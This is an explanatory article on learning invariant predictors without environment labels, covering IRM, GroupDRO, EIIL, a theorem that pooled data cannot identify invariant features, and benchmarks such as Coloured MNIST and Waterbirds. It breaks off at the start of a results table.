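# Learning invariant predictors without labelled environments

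## What is an invariant predictor, and why are environment labels often missing?

An invariant predictor is a machine learning model that relies only on features whose relation to the label (the answer the model has to predict) stays the same when circumstances change. Ordinary training favours any pattern that helps on the training data, including patterns that stop holding when the model is used in a different hospital, country or year. Most methods for learning an invariant predictor need training data already sorted by circumstance. Such data is usually unavailable, and since about 2020 researchers have tried to do without the sorting.

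The standard example is a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs through a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture correctly, with 99% confidence. For a cow on the seashore, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no cow. They then compared errors in familiar and new locations using images from camera traps, the motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Each camera stays in one spot, so its background barely changes. A classifier trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest misidentified the animal in 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from nine other locations. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so that probably doesn't explain the gap. Cropping each image to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the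 rate was still more than twice as high in the new locations. Background is therefore only part of the problem; lighting and camera angle also change between locations. Researchers still use these images to test generalization to new places, most recently in *WildIng* (2026).

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the cow example to explain why sorting pictures by environment matters. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another country do. Within either country, "green means cow" is a good rule. Only a comparison of the two shows that the rule's strength varies, which suggests that it might fail altogether in a third country. Pooling the pictures without country labels makes that comparison impossible.

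### Environments and the invariance condition

Each country in that story is an *environment*, a part of the data that comes from one set of circumstances. Some relations between features and labels differ from one environment to another. A *partition* assigns every training example to an environment. The single folder is *pooled data*, with no record of which environment each example came from. Green pasture is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. The cow's shape is an *invariant feature* because its relation to the label is the same in every environment.

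To state this exactly, write Φ for the function that turns a raw input X into features, and Y for the label. The features satisfy the invariance condition if, for every feature value h and every pair of environments e and e′,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h,\, e] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h,\, e'].$$

This means that, among examples whose features equal h, the average label is the same in every environment. For a yes-or-no label coded as 1 or 0, that average is the probability of "yes". A slightly stronger version requires the whole distribution of the label to match, and *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) calls this version the standard premise of the field.

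Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the condition with a numerical example. A quantity X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂, with random noise at each step. X₁ and the noise in Y each have a variance of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. If you predict Y from X₁ alone, the best coefficient is 1 in both environments. If you predict it from X₂ alone, the best coefficient is about 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. If you use both, the best predictor puts a weight of about 0.91 on X₂ in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and almost nothing on X₁. The more accurate model in training therefore relies mostly on an *effect* of Y. If a new environment fixes X₂ at a million, that model's predictions are useless, while the rule based on X₁ works as well as before.

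This is why many researchers identify invariant features with causes. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *ZIN* that the literature has no single definition of invariant features, and they define them as the direct causes of the label. The probability of the label given its direct causes stays the same under any intervention that doesn't act directly on the label, which isn't guaranteed for other features.

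The condition has two weaknesses. First, useless features can satisfy it. A Φ that maps every input to the same value is invariant as long as the label is equally common in every environment, so training must also optimize for accuracy. Second, invariance holds only relative to a particular set of environments. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of cat and dog photographs in two environments. The photographer's signature goes with cats 90% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other, so the condition rules it out. But the water background goes with cats 90% of the time in both, so it counts as invariant unless the photographs are divided in a way that makes this percentage differ between environments.

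### ERM, IRM and GroupDRO

Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It picks the model f with the lowest average loss over all n training examples, where the loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction is:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Environments appear nowhere in this formula. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed as the alternative, looks for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in all environments at once. Taken literally, that requires solving a separate optimization problem for each environment inside the main one. Their practical version replaces this with an *invariance penalty*:

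$$\min_\Phi \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here Φ is now the whole model, Rᵉ is its average loss (its *risk*) in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The model's output is multiplied by w, which is fixed at 1. The gradient shows whether slightly raising or lowering w would reduce the loss in environment e. If it would, the model isn't optimal there, and the penalty grows.

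Their test case, *Coloured MNIST*, illustrates this, and nearly every later method is tested on it. It uses the handwritten digits of the standard MNIST dataset, labelling digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1. A random quarter of the labels are then flipped, so digit shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. Each image is also coloured red or green. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and 10% in the test environment. A model that uses only colour is 85% accurate across two training environments of equal size, but 10% accurate at test. A model that uses only shape is at most 75% accurate, but it can reach that in every environment.

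The colour-only model that best fits the pooled data predicts with 85% confidence. That is too high for the first environment, where colour predicts the label 80% of the time, and too low for the second, where the figure is 90%. The gradients are therefore about +0.09 and −0.09, which gives a small penalty that comes entirely from the difference between 80% and 90%. A shape-only model with 75% confidence has a penalty of exactly zero, because its confidence matches its accuracy in both environments. The colour model still has the lower cross-entropy loss (0.42 per example against 0.56), so λ has to exceed roughly 19 for the shape model to have the lower penalised loss.

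IRM is also not guaranteed to succeed, even when the data are correctly partitioned into environments. The proof that it finds the invariant predictor covers linear models with enough sufficiently different environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) cites a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which neither IRM nor related methods consistently beat ERM on image tasks.

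The other main objective starts from groups. A *group* is a combination of a class label and a spurious attribute, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

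where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The method needs a group label for every training example, though not at test time. In return, it protects against any change in the proportions of the groups, since no mixture of groups can have a higher loss than the worst one alone. There is a catch for large neural networks. A network that fits every training example perfectly has zero loss in every group, and then GroupDRO has nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues got their gains only after they stopped training early or penalized large weights heavily.

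They also built *Waterbirds*, the dataset that most of this literature uses. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, placing 95% of the waterbirds on ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds in forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. These are typical *minority examples*, in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. Average accuracy hides errors on them, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. An ERM model scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

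IRM looks for features with a stable relation to the label, whereas GroupDRO places no condition on the features. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that minimizing the worst error across environments amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' errors. In their X₁ and X₂ example, minimizing any such average gives a model with a large weight on X₂. GroupDRO avoids this problem on Waterbirds because its groups are finer than environments. A model that relies on the background fails on waterbirds on land, and that group's loss then dominates the objective.

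Because groups are this fine, a group can't take the place of an environment in IRM. Every image in the group "waterbirds on land" has the label "waterbird", so the invariance condition has nothing to compare. Papers do not always distinguish the two. Creager and colleagues use "domains", "environments" and "groups" interchangeably, and feed the environments they infer to either objective. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, explicitly convert environments into groups, forming one group for each combination of label and inferred environment. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, returned to an invariance penalty.

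Three more datasets recur alongside Waterbirds:

- *CelebA* has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair when only 1,387 of the pictures show blond men.
- *MultiNLI* has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, while words like "never" and "nothing" turn up suspiciously often in the contradictions.
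- *CivilComments* asks whether an online comment is toxic, a label that is spuriously associated with mentions of eight demographic identities, and the version in the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) scores models on the resulting groups, which overlap.

The four datasets contain different kinds of shift. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) listed spurious correlation for Waterbirds and CelebA but not for the two text datasets, where they instead found that some attributes or classes are much rarer than others. A method that does well on all four may be helping with rare attributes or classes as much as with spurious features.

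### Why the labels are missing

Environment labels are often missing because whoever compiled the dataset discarded them. The original handwriting data behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and its compilers shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling is normal practice because most learning algorithms assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. Liu and colleagues describe the same loss on a larger scale in modern datasets, which frequently combine several sources without recording which one each example came from.

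In other cases people would have to add the labels by hand, which is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just Train Twice* that for toxicity classification an annotator has to mark every demographic identity that a comment mentions. The version of CivilComments that Yang and colleagues used has 148,304 training comments, so labelling eight identities would take nearly 1.2 million yes-or-no judgements. Privacy can also rule out labelling, as when a company or hospital is not allowed to collect the relevant attribute. Even when a medical image comes with the IDs of the scanner, department and hospital, it remains unclear which of these should define the environments, as Creager and colleagues note.

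Environment labels are hardest to obtain when nobody has thought of the feature they would record. To annotate backgrounds in Waterbirds, you must already suspect that backgrounds are the problem. Pezeshki and colleagues cite chest X-ray classifiers from the COVID-19 pandemic that relied on cues such as the patient's age or position, and they add that some misleading patterns may be invisible to humans. A larger annotation budget would not help with patterns that annotators cannot see.

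Lin and colleagues proved that pooled inputs and labels alone cannot determine which features are invariant, so a method without environment labels has to add an assumption or more data. The most common approach is to infer a partition of the data into environments, often from the errors of a *reference model*, a first model that relies on the spurious feature, and then to run IRM or GroupDRO as if the partition were real. Some methods skip the environments and give extra weight to the training examples that a first model gets wrong. Many of these methods train without group labels but still use a small validation set with true group labels to choose their settings. Lin and colleagues add *auxiliary variables*, such as the time or place of each observation, which many datasets already include and which may contain some information about the missing environments.

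## Can pooled data alone show which features are invariant?

No. Lin and colleagues showed this first with an example small enough to check by hand, and then with a general theorem.

### One table, two explanations

The example reduces Coloured MNIST to three binary variables: the digit's shape, its colour and the label. Half the labels are 0 and half are 1. In the pooled data, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time. Shape and colour are independent given the label, so the joint probabilities are products. For example, both features match the label with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375.

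Two causal stories fit these numbers. In the *shape story*, a coin toss sets the shape, and the label matches the shape 75% of the time. The colour depends on the label and matches it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2. This is how Coloured MNIST works. In the *colour story*, a coin toss sets the colour, and the label matches the colour 85% of the time. The shape depends on the label and matches it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2. In both stories, the two environments are the same size.

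| | Pooled data | Shape story, env. 1 | Shape story, env. 2 | Colour story, env. 1 | Colour story, env. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the label | 0.6375 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 |
| Only shape matches | 0.1125 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| Only colour matches | 0.2125 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 |
| Neither matches | 0.0375 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 |

Averaging the two environments in either story gives exactly the pooled column, but the invariant feature is shape in one story and colour in the other. With the true partition, it is easy to tell which feature is invariant. In the shape story, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour moves from 80% to 90%. In the colour story, colour stays at 85% and shape drops from 80% to 70%.

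Without the partition, a learner gets the same input in both stories and so returns the same model. If that model uses colour, it will be 85% accurate everywhere in the colour story, but in the shape story its accuracy will fall to 10% on the Coloured MNIST test set. A model that uses shape has the opposite problem. More data won't help, since a bigger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same four numbers. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the chance of picking shape is the same in both stories, so the chances of being right in each add up to at most 100%.

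You also can't find the true partition by searching for one that looks right, because the pooled data can be split to fit either story. You can recreate the shape story by putting into environment 1 a random 47% of the examples whose colour matches the label and a random 67% of those whose colour doesn't. You can recreate the colour story by instead putting in a random 53% of the examples whose shape matches the label and a random 40% of the rest. Apart from sampling noise, each partition has exactly the statistics of its story.

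### The general theorem

Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues extends this beyond the toy example. For any pooled distribution of inputs and labels generated from invariant features X_v and spurious features X_s, another data-generating process produces the same distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process.

The proof relies on the fact that you can break a joint probability into steps in any order. In particular,

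$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\; P(Y \mid X_s)\; P(X_v \mid Y, X_s).$$

The right-hand side describes the rival process, which draws the spurious features first, then the label from them, and finally the features that were invariant in the original process from both. For this to count as a causal model, each step must be a fixed function of its causes and independent noise. The proof constructs such a function for the label by drawing a random number η uniformly between 0 and 1 and applying the inverse of the cumulative distribution of Y given X_s to it. In the example, a digit of colour 1 has label 0 with probability 15%, so the function sets its label to 0 if η is at most 0.15 and to 1 otherwise. The proof generates X_v in the same way, using a second random number.

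When there are several invariant features, the proof treats just one of them as non-invariant and keeps the rest, so the false set of invariant features can be mostly right. The proof matches only the pooled distribution and doesn't construct environments for the rival process. Two environments are easy to add if the feature treated as non-invariant is noisy, because its link to the label can be slightly stronger in one and weaker by the same amount in the other, which leaves the average unchanged.

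The theorem shows that no method can find the invariant features from pooled inputs and labels for *every* data-generating process. A method can still work under a stated assumption, and Lin and colleagues point out the assumptions behind several existing methods. Environment inference and Just Train Twice need a first model that relies heavily on the spurious feature. Heterogeneous Risk Minimization needs spurious features to vary more between clusters of examples than causal features do. These assumptions may be reasonable in many applications. But in the colour story, an ordinary first model relies mostly on colour, which is the invariant feature, so the assumption behind environment inference and Just Train Twice fails.

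### Testing the colour story on images

Lin and colleagues turned the colour example into an image dataset called MCOLOR. It is a counterpart to Coloured MNIST in which colour is the invariant feature and digit shape is the spurious one. In the test environment, shape matches the label only 10% of the time.

They compared ERM, IRM, EIIL and LfF on both datasets. EIIL, the environment inference method of Creager and colleagues, searches for a partition of the data that makes a first model's predictions look unstable. LfF ("learning from failure") gives extra weight to examples that a biased first model gets wrong. Only IRM received the true environment labels. The last row of the table shows ERM's performance when it is given only the invariant feature.

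| Accuracy (%) | Coloured MNIST, training | Coloured MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| LfF | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| IRM with true labels | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the invariant feature only | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

EIIL matches IRM on Coloured MNIST without using environment labels, but it does far worse than ordinary training (ERM) on MCOLOR. ERM and LfF do fairly well on MCOLOR but badly on Coloured MNIST. Of these four methods, only IRM does reasonably well on both datasets.

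The training accuracies also support the theory. For each method without environment labels, accuracy differs by at most 1.5 points between the two datasets, as expected if identical pooled statistics lead the method to the same model both times. IRM's training accuracy rises from 71.4% to 84.9% because the environment labels lead it to use a different feature.

MCOLOR is contrived. Anyone who wanted a digit classifier would choose shape over colour, but they would be relying on knowledge of the task that the pooled data don't contain. For patterns that humans can't see, perhaps nobody has that knowledge.

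### The same problem in graph data

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) found the same obstacle for graphs, which are networks of nodes and links. A molecule is a typical example, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. The paper assumes that each graph contains an invariant part, whose relation to the label is stable, and a spurious part, whose relation to the label varies.

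In the simplest model, a coin toss sets the label, and two features each indicate it with some error rate. Suppose the invariant feature is wrong 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious feature is wrong 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. In an equal mixture of the two environments, both features are wrong 20% of the time. Swapping their roles would not change the pooled data, so any algorithm that uses only this data and correctly identifies the invariant feature in one version must get it wrong in the other.

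Some methods for graphs try to create the missing environments by cutting each graph into estimated invariant and spurious pieces and recombining pieces from different graphs. Chen and colleagues show how this can backfire. Suppose the invariant piece is wrong 25% of the time in the training environments, and the spurious piece 10% or 20%. If the method confuses the two pieces, the recombined graphs pair each label with a random invariant piece, which is now wrong 50% of the time and carries no information about the label. The spurious piece keeps its average error rate of 15%, so the new data reinforce the original mistake.

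Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to make the problem solvable:

- *Variation sufficiency*, or environment sufficiency, requires every spurious piece to have a different relation to the label in at least two training environments, while the invariant piece keeps the same relation. Without this, even true environment labels can't separate the two.
- *Variation consistency* requires the invariant and spurious pieces to keep the same order of strength. If the spurious piece is the better predictor in one environment, it has to be the better predictor in all of them.

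The second assumption excludes their 10%-and-30% mixture, in which the order flips. (Their formula for it is weaker than their explanation, because it only requires the two strengths to differ within each environment, which that mixture satisfies.) They also write that the assumption resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but it doesn't. In the shape story, the invariant feature is wrong 25% of the time and the spurious one 20% or 10%, so the spurious feature is stronger in both environments. In the colour story, the invariant feature is wrong 15% of the time and the spurious one 20% or 30%, so the invariant feature is stronger in both. Both stories satisfy variation consistency and still produce the same pooled table. To choose between them, you would have to know *which* feature is stronger, which the assumption doesn't specify.

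Their own method, GALA, trains an "assistant" model in the ordinary way and separates the examples the model gets right from those it gets wrong. It then looks for the piece that graphs with the same label have in common across the two sets. Besides the two assumptions, the proof that GALA works requires that the spurious pieces in the two sets share no information once the label is known, and that the size of the invariant piece is fixed in advance. If the proof is correct, these extra conditions must fail in at least one of Lin's two stories.

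GALA did well in experiments. On a synthetic three-class task with an invariant piece of strength 0.8 and a spurious piece of strength 0.6, it reached 84.3% accuracy, against 77.3% for ERM. When the strengths were 0.7 and 0.9, GALA reached 72.5% and ERM 42.7%. Two methods that infer environments for graphs, MoleOOD and GIL, reached 34.8% and 40.1% on this harder version, where guessing gives about 33%. So GALA can work whether the spurious feature is weaker or stronger than the invariant one. But no two of the four synthetic datasets had the same pooled statistics with the roles of the pieces reversed, so the experiment has no counterpart to MCOLOR, where the theorem guarantees a failure.

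Later work on graphs has looked for different assumptions. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024) aims for one that holds whether the spurious correlation is strong or weak. Its method first trains a model without labels, then uses the resulting features to train a second model that avoids the spurious piece. This no longer requires an assumption about relative strength, but it does assume that the features learned without labels fully capture the spurious piece.

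### Causal graphs that observation cannot separate

Researchers in causal discovery, who try to infer cause and effect from data, know this problem well. As diagrams, the shape story is shape → label → colour, and the colour story is colour → label → shape. Both imply exactly one independence: once you know the label, shape gives no further information about colour. A third diagram, in which the label causes both shape and colour, implies the same thing. In that diagram neither feature directly causes the label, so there is no invariant feature under Lin and colleagues' definition.

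Observational data can still rule out some diagrams. If shape and colour were two unrelated causes of the label, they would agree half the time. In the pooled data they agree 67.5% of the time, so that diagram is wrong. The remaining diagrams form a *Markov equivalence class*, a set of diagrams that imply the same independences. *Learning Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions* (Kumar, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) notes that for linear models with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, observational data can't narrow this set any further.

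An experiment could show whether shape or colour causes the label. Changing the shape by hand would tend to change the label if shape is the cause, but would leave it unchanged if colour is. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) recommends new interventions because they can distinguish causal structures that fit the existing data about equally well.

Labelled environments can take the place of an experiment. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves that a base environment and two sufficiently different auxiliary ones are enough to identify a whole causal graph, however many variables it has. The causal mechanisms can be nonlinear, but they must be invertible, there must be no hidden common causes, and every source of noise must shift between environments. Some earlier results needed more environments as the number of variables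 grew. This is consistent with Theorem 1, because the method compares the distributions of the separate environments and therefore needs data labelled by environment.

Even environment labels aren't always enough to show which features are invariant. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives a two-feature example in which two labelled environments leave two possible answers, one feature alone or both together, and a third environment is needed to decide between them. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that two of its assumptions are separately necessary for invariance to identify the direct causes. Without the first, an incomplete set of causes can pass the invariance test, and without the second, a set that includes effects of the target label can pass. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) likewise makes the diversity of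 the environments the deciding condition.

### Assumptions that can settle the question

Some assumptions about the form of the data make it possible to recover the separate environments' distributions from pooled data. Kumar and colleagues study linear models with Gaussian noise in which each environment changes how one variable is generated. Each environment then has its own multivariate Gaussian distribution, and a mixture of a fixed number of these can be separated in only one way. With enough data, their algorithm recovers each environment's distribution and its share of the mixture without environment labels. The binary example can't be separated this way, because averaging two tables of probabilities gives another table, and infinitely many pairs of tables have the same average.

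This is a narrow exception to the pessimistic picture. To get a causal graph from the separated distributions, Kumar and colleagues also need a sample known to come from the unaltered system, and even then they may recover only a class of graphs. Outside the linear Gaussian setting, separation can fail even when the causal graph is known. *Disentangling Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions* (Kumar and Sinha, 2022) gives an example of this and conditions on the network and the interventions that make the answer unique. More recently, *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) presented a framework that does not generally need environment labels, though it too depends on distributional assumptions. One of its settings, for instance, requires two environments between which the variance of each hidden variable changes by a different ratio.

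*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIVA, a method that looks for the missing environment information in the inputs. It searches for input features that are independent of the label and uses them to divide the data. Suppose that, in the cow example, photographs from two countries differ in resolution but cows are equally common in both. Resolution is then independent of whether a photograph shows a cow, but dividing the photographs by resolution separates the countries and reveals that "green means cow" is more reliable in one than in the other.

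The proof assumes that an effect of the label is normally correlated with it, so a feature independent of the label can't be one of its effects. A feature that isn't an effect of the label adds no information about it once you know the label's direct causes. Splitting the data on a feature independent of the label therefore can't make the true causes look unstable.

As Tan and colleagues point out, TIVA doesn't contradict Theorem 1. The rival process, in which pasture causes cows, is still mathematically possible, but it would make resolution and cows independent only through an exact numerical cancellation. TIVA assumes that no such cancellation occurs (the *faithfulness* assumption). It also needs every spurious feature to change its relation to the label when the data are split on the independent features. You can check from the data whether a feature is independent of the label, but you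 can't check this requirement, because a spurious feature that violates it will look just like an invariant one. In the shape-and-colour example, both features are correlated with the label, so TIVA has no feature on which to split the data.

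## How does adversarial environment inference split a dataset?

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), the method of Creager and colleagues, splits a dataset without extra information such as image resolution. It assumes that ordinary training produces a model that relies on the spurious feature. It then searches adversarially, choosing the division of the data on which that model violates the invariance condition most. A second model, trained on the resulting environments, must predict without the spurious feature.

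### The procedure

EIIL has five steps:

1. Train a reference model Φ̃ on the pooled data with ERM, then freeze it.
2. Give every training example i a number qᵢ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it belongs to environment 1. These numbers start at random values.
3. Adjust the qᵢ by gradient steps until the invariance penalty of the frozen model is as large as possible.
4. Assign each example to an environment at random, using its final qᵢ.
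5. Train a new model from scratch on these environments, with IRM or GroupDRO.

Step 3 takes the penalty from IRM and replaces the fixed environments with the soft assignments. With N training examples, and with qᵢ(1) = qᵢ and qᵢ(2) = 1 − qᵢ, the loss in environment e and the quantity to maximize are

$$\tilde R^e(\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i), y_i), \qquad q^* = \arg\max_q \sum_{e=1}^{2} \big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, \tilde R^e(w\cdot\tilde\Phi, q)\big\|.$$

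IRM keeps the environments fixed and searches for a model with a small penalty. EIIL first keeps the model fixed and searches for environments that make the penalty large. This search takes little compute because it involves only one number per training example. On Waterbirds, EIIL took 4.74 hours in total, compared with 4.72 for GroupDRO alone. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updates to the model and the environments, but found no benefit.

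For a yes-or-no task, you can work out the best split by hand. Let sᵢ be the reference model's score for example i, positive for "yes" and negative for "no", and let pᵢ be the probability of "yes" that follows from it. With cross-entropy loss, the example contributes the gradient

$$g_i = (p_i - y_i)\, s_i.$$

If the reference model classifies an example correctly, gᵢ is negative, because a larger w would make the prediction more confident and lower the loss. If the model is wrong, gᵢ is positive. An environment's penalty is the size of the sum of its gradients, so positive and negative gradients in the same environment cancel out. The total penalty is largest when nothing cancels, which happens when one environment contains every example the reference model gets right and the other contains every example it gets wrong.

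This also shows why the reference model shouldn't be trained for too long. If it classifies every training example correctly, all the gradients are negative and every split has the same total penalty, so the penalty can't be used to choose between splits. ERM reaches 100% training accuracy on Waterbirds, so Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for only one epoch (one pass through the data). They found that longer training gave worse results, and suspect that the network learns easy background features first.

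### The split on Coloured MNIST

Suppose the reference model uses only colour. It misclassifies exactly the digits whose colour disagrees with the label. The best split puts the 85% of digits whose colour agrees with the label into one environment and the other 15% into the second. The relationship between colour and label therefore reverses between the environments, while shape still matches the label 75% of the time in both, because shape and colour are independent given the label. A model that must satisfy the invariance condition across these two environments can use shape but not colour.

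Creager and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that, for such a reference model, no other split violates the condition more than this one. To measure the violation, they group the examples by the model's output, compare each group's average label in the two environments, and average the difference over the dataset. When the model's output is the colour, the average label for either colour is 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the gap is 1, the largest possible for a label coded as 0 or 1. The original environments of Coloured MNIST have a gap of only 0.1 (90% against 80%).

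Each of EIIL's two parts contains digits from both original environments, so it hasn't recovered those environments here. It doesn't need data from more than one environment, and *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) applied it to Coloured MNIST with a single training environment. This is convenient, but any feature that predicts the label imperfectly will look unstable once you split the data on that feature's errors. The procedure doesn't test whether colour really is unstable, and relies entirely on the assumption about the reference model for that conclusion.

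### Can the true cause look unstable too?

Lin and colleagues formalize this weakness. Their theory requires that, once you know the label's direct causes, an example's environment never helps predict its label, whichever partition the method chooses. They prove in Corollary 1 that this requirement fails when the environment assignments can depend freely on the label. They name EIIL as an instance because it learns a separate weight for each example.

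The simplest bad partition splits the data by label, putting every image labelled 1 in one environment and every image labelled 0 in the other. Among images of the digits 5 to 9, the average label is then 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Shape, the true cause of the label, therefore looks as unstable as colour, and no useful feature satisfies the invariance condition.

Creager and colleagues propose a shortcut for large datasets that comes close to this problem. It sorts examples into bins according to the reference model's output. Within each bin, it puts examples with one label into environment 1 and those with the other into environment 2. A very confident model fills only two bins, "predicted 1" and "predicted 0". You can then combine the halves of these bins in two ways. Grouping examples by label gives the label split, while grouping them by whether the prediction was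 correct gives the error split. Both splits have a gap of 1, and Creager and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has several optima. In their experiments, the shortcut amounted to the error split.

The gradient objective does distinguish the two. The table compares three splits of Coloured MNIST for a reference model that uses only colour and predicts with 85% confidence. The middle columns give the share of digits labelled 1 among those whose colour or shape indicates label 1, in environment 1 and then environment 2.

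| Split | Colour points to 1 | Shape points to 1 | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environments | 80% / 90% | 75% / 75% | 0.09 |
| By label | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0 |
| By agreement of colour and label | 100% / 0% | 75% / 75% | 0.44 |

The label split gets a penalty of zero because the many small negative gradients in each environment exactly cancel the few large positive ones. So although EIIL could choose the label split, its objective favors other splits in this case.

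The frozen reference model gives a second kind of protection. In the framework that Lin and colleagues analyse, each candidate model is judged on the partition that is worst for it, so a shape-based model would be judged on a split based on the errors that shape makes. EIIL chooses its partition once, against the reference model, and the new model only has to be invariant across that partition. The corollary shows that EIIL has no general guarantee, but not that it fails on any given dataset.

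An experiment by Lin and colleagues gives an idea of what the freedom costs. In their synthetic data, the reliability of the spurious feature depends on location. When their own method could use only the location to form environments, its accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.3%. When it could use the inputs and labels instead, accuracy fell to 58.9%, almost the same as EIIL's 58.7%. ERM reached only 16.6%. Letting the assignments depend on the label therefore did real damage, but about 70% of the improvement over ERM remained. (In practice their method also fixes the partition before the final stage of training, which makes the comparison with EIIL fairly close.)

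Both protections depend on which errors the reference model makes. A model that predicts the same class for every example is wrong on exactly one class, so splitting on its errors is the same as splitting on the label. If the reference model relies on the true cause, EIIL will split the examples by whether that cause predicts their label correctly, which makes the cause look unstable.

### When ordinary training favours the invariant feature

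Creager and colleagues tested this second kind of failure by changing the share of flipped labels in Coloured MNIST. Colour agrees with the final label 85% of the time regardless of this share. Shape agrees with it 75% of the time when a quarter of the labels are flipped, but 90% of the time when only a tenth are.

EIIL should break down when fewer than roughly 15% of labels are flipped. An ideal reference model uses both colour and shape, and follows the more reliable one when they conflict. With more than 15% of labels flipped, colour is more reliable, so the model's errors are still exactly the digits whose colour disagrees with the label, and the model doesn't have to ignore shape for EIIL to work. With less than 15% flipped, the model follows shape, and its errors are the digits with flipped labels. EIIL then puts those digits in their own environment. Shape always matches the label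 in one environment and never in the other, while colour matches it 85% of the time in both, so the new model learns colour and fails at test.

The results fit this prediction. With more than 20% of labels flipped, EIIL did as well as or better than IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM performed well and EIIL failed. When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with a hand-coded rule that uses only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level, so the reference model had caused the failure. They saw the same pattern in a synthetic regression task. They set the mix of true and spurious features in the reference model by hand, and EIIL found useful environments only when the spurious feature dominated.

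Lin and colleagues ran an independent check on synthetic data in which the reliability of a spurious feature changes over time. The table gives accuracy in the worst of four test environments.

| Invariant feature agrees with label | Spurious feature agrees, on average | ERM | EIIL | IRM with true environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3 | 16.8 | 85.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0 | 46.7 | 83.3 |
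| 90% | 95% | 23.4 | 53.8 | 76.5 |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8 | 49.2 | 75.7 |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1 | 56.4 | 73.4 |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6 | 59.4 | 65.3 |

EIIL did worse than ERM only in the first row, where it lost 40 points. That was the only case where the invariant feature was clearly the better predictor. EIIL was also well behind IRM in most of the other rows, so a reference model with the right bias doesn't guarantee a good partition.

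This is a practical problem because you can't tell from the pooled data which row you are in. Creager and colleagues suggest using validation data with the kind of shift you expect at test, and running EIIL only if the reference model does much worse on it than on the training data. This is sensible, but it requires some information about the missing environments.

### Results on four datasets

Creager and colleagues report the following accuracies. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, they are worst-group accuracies.

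| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
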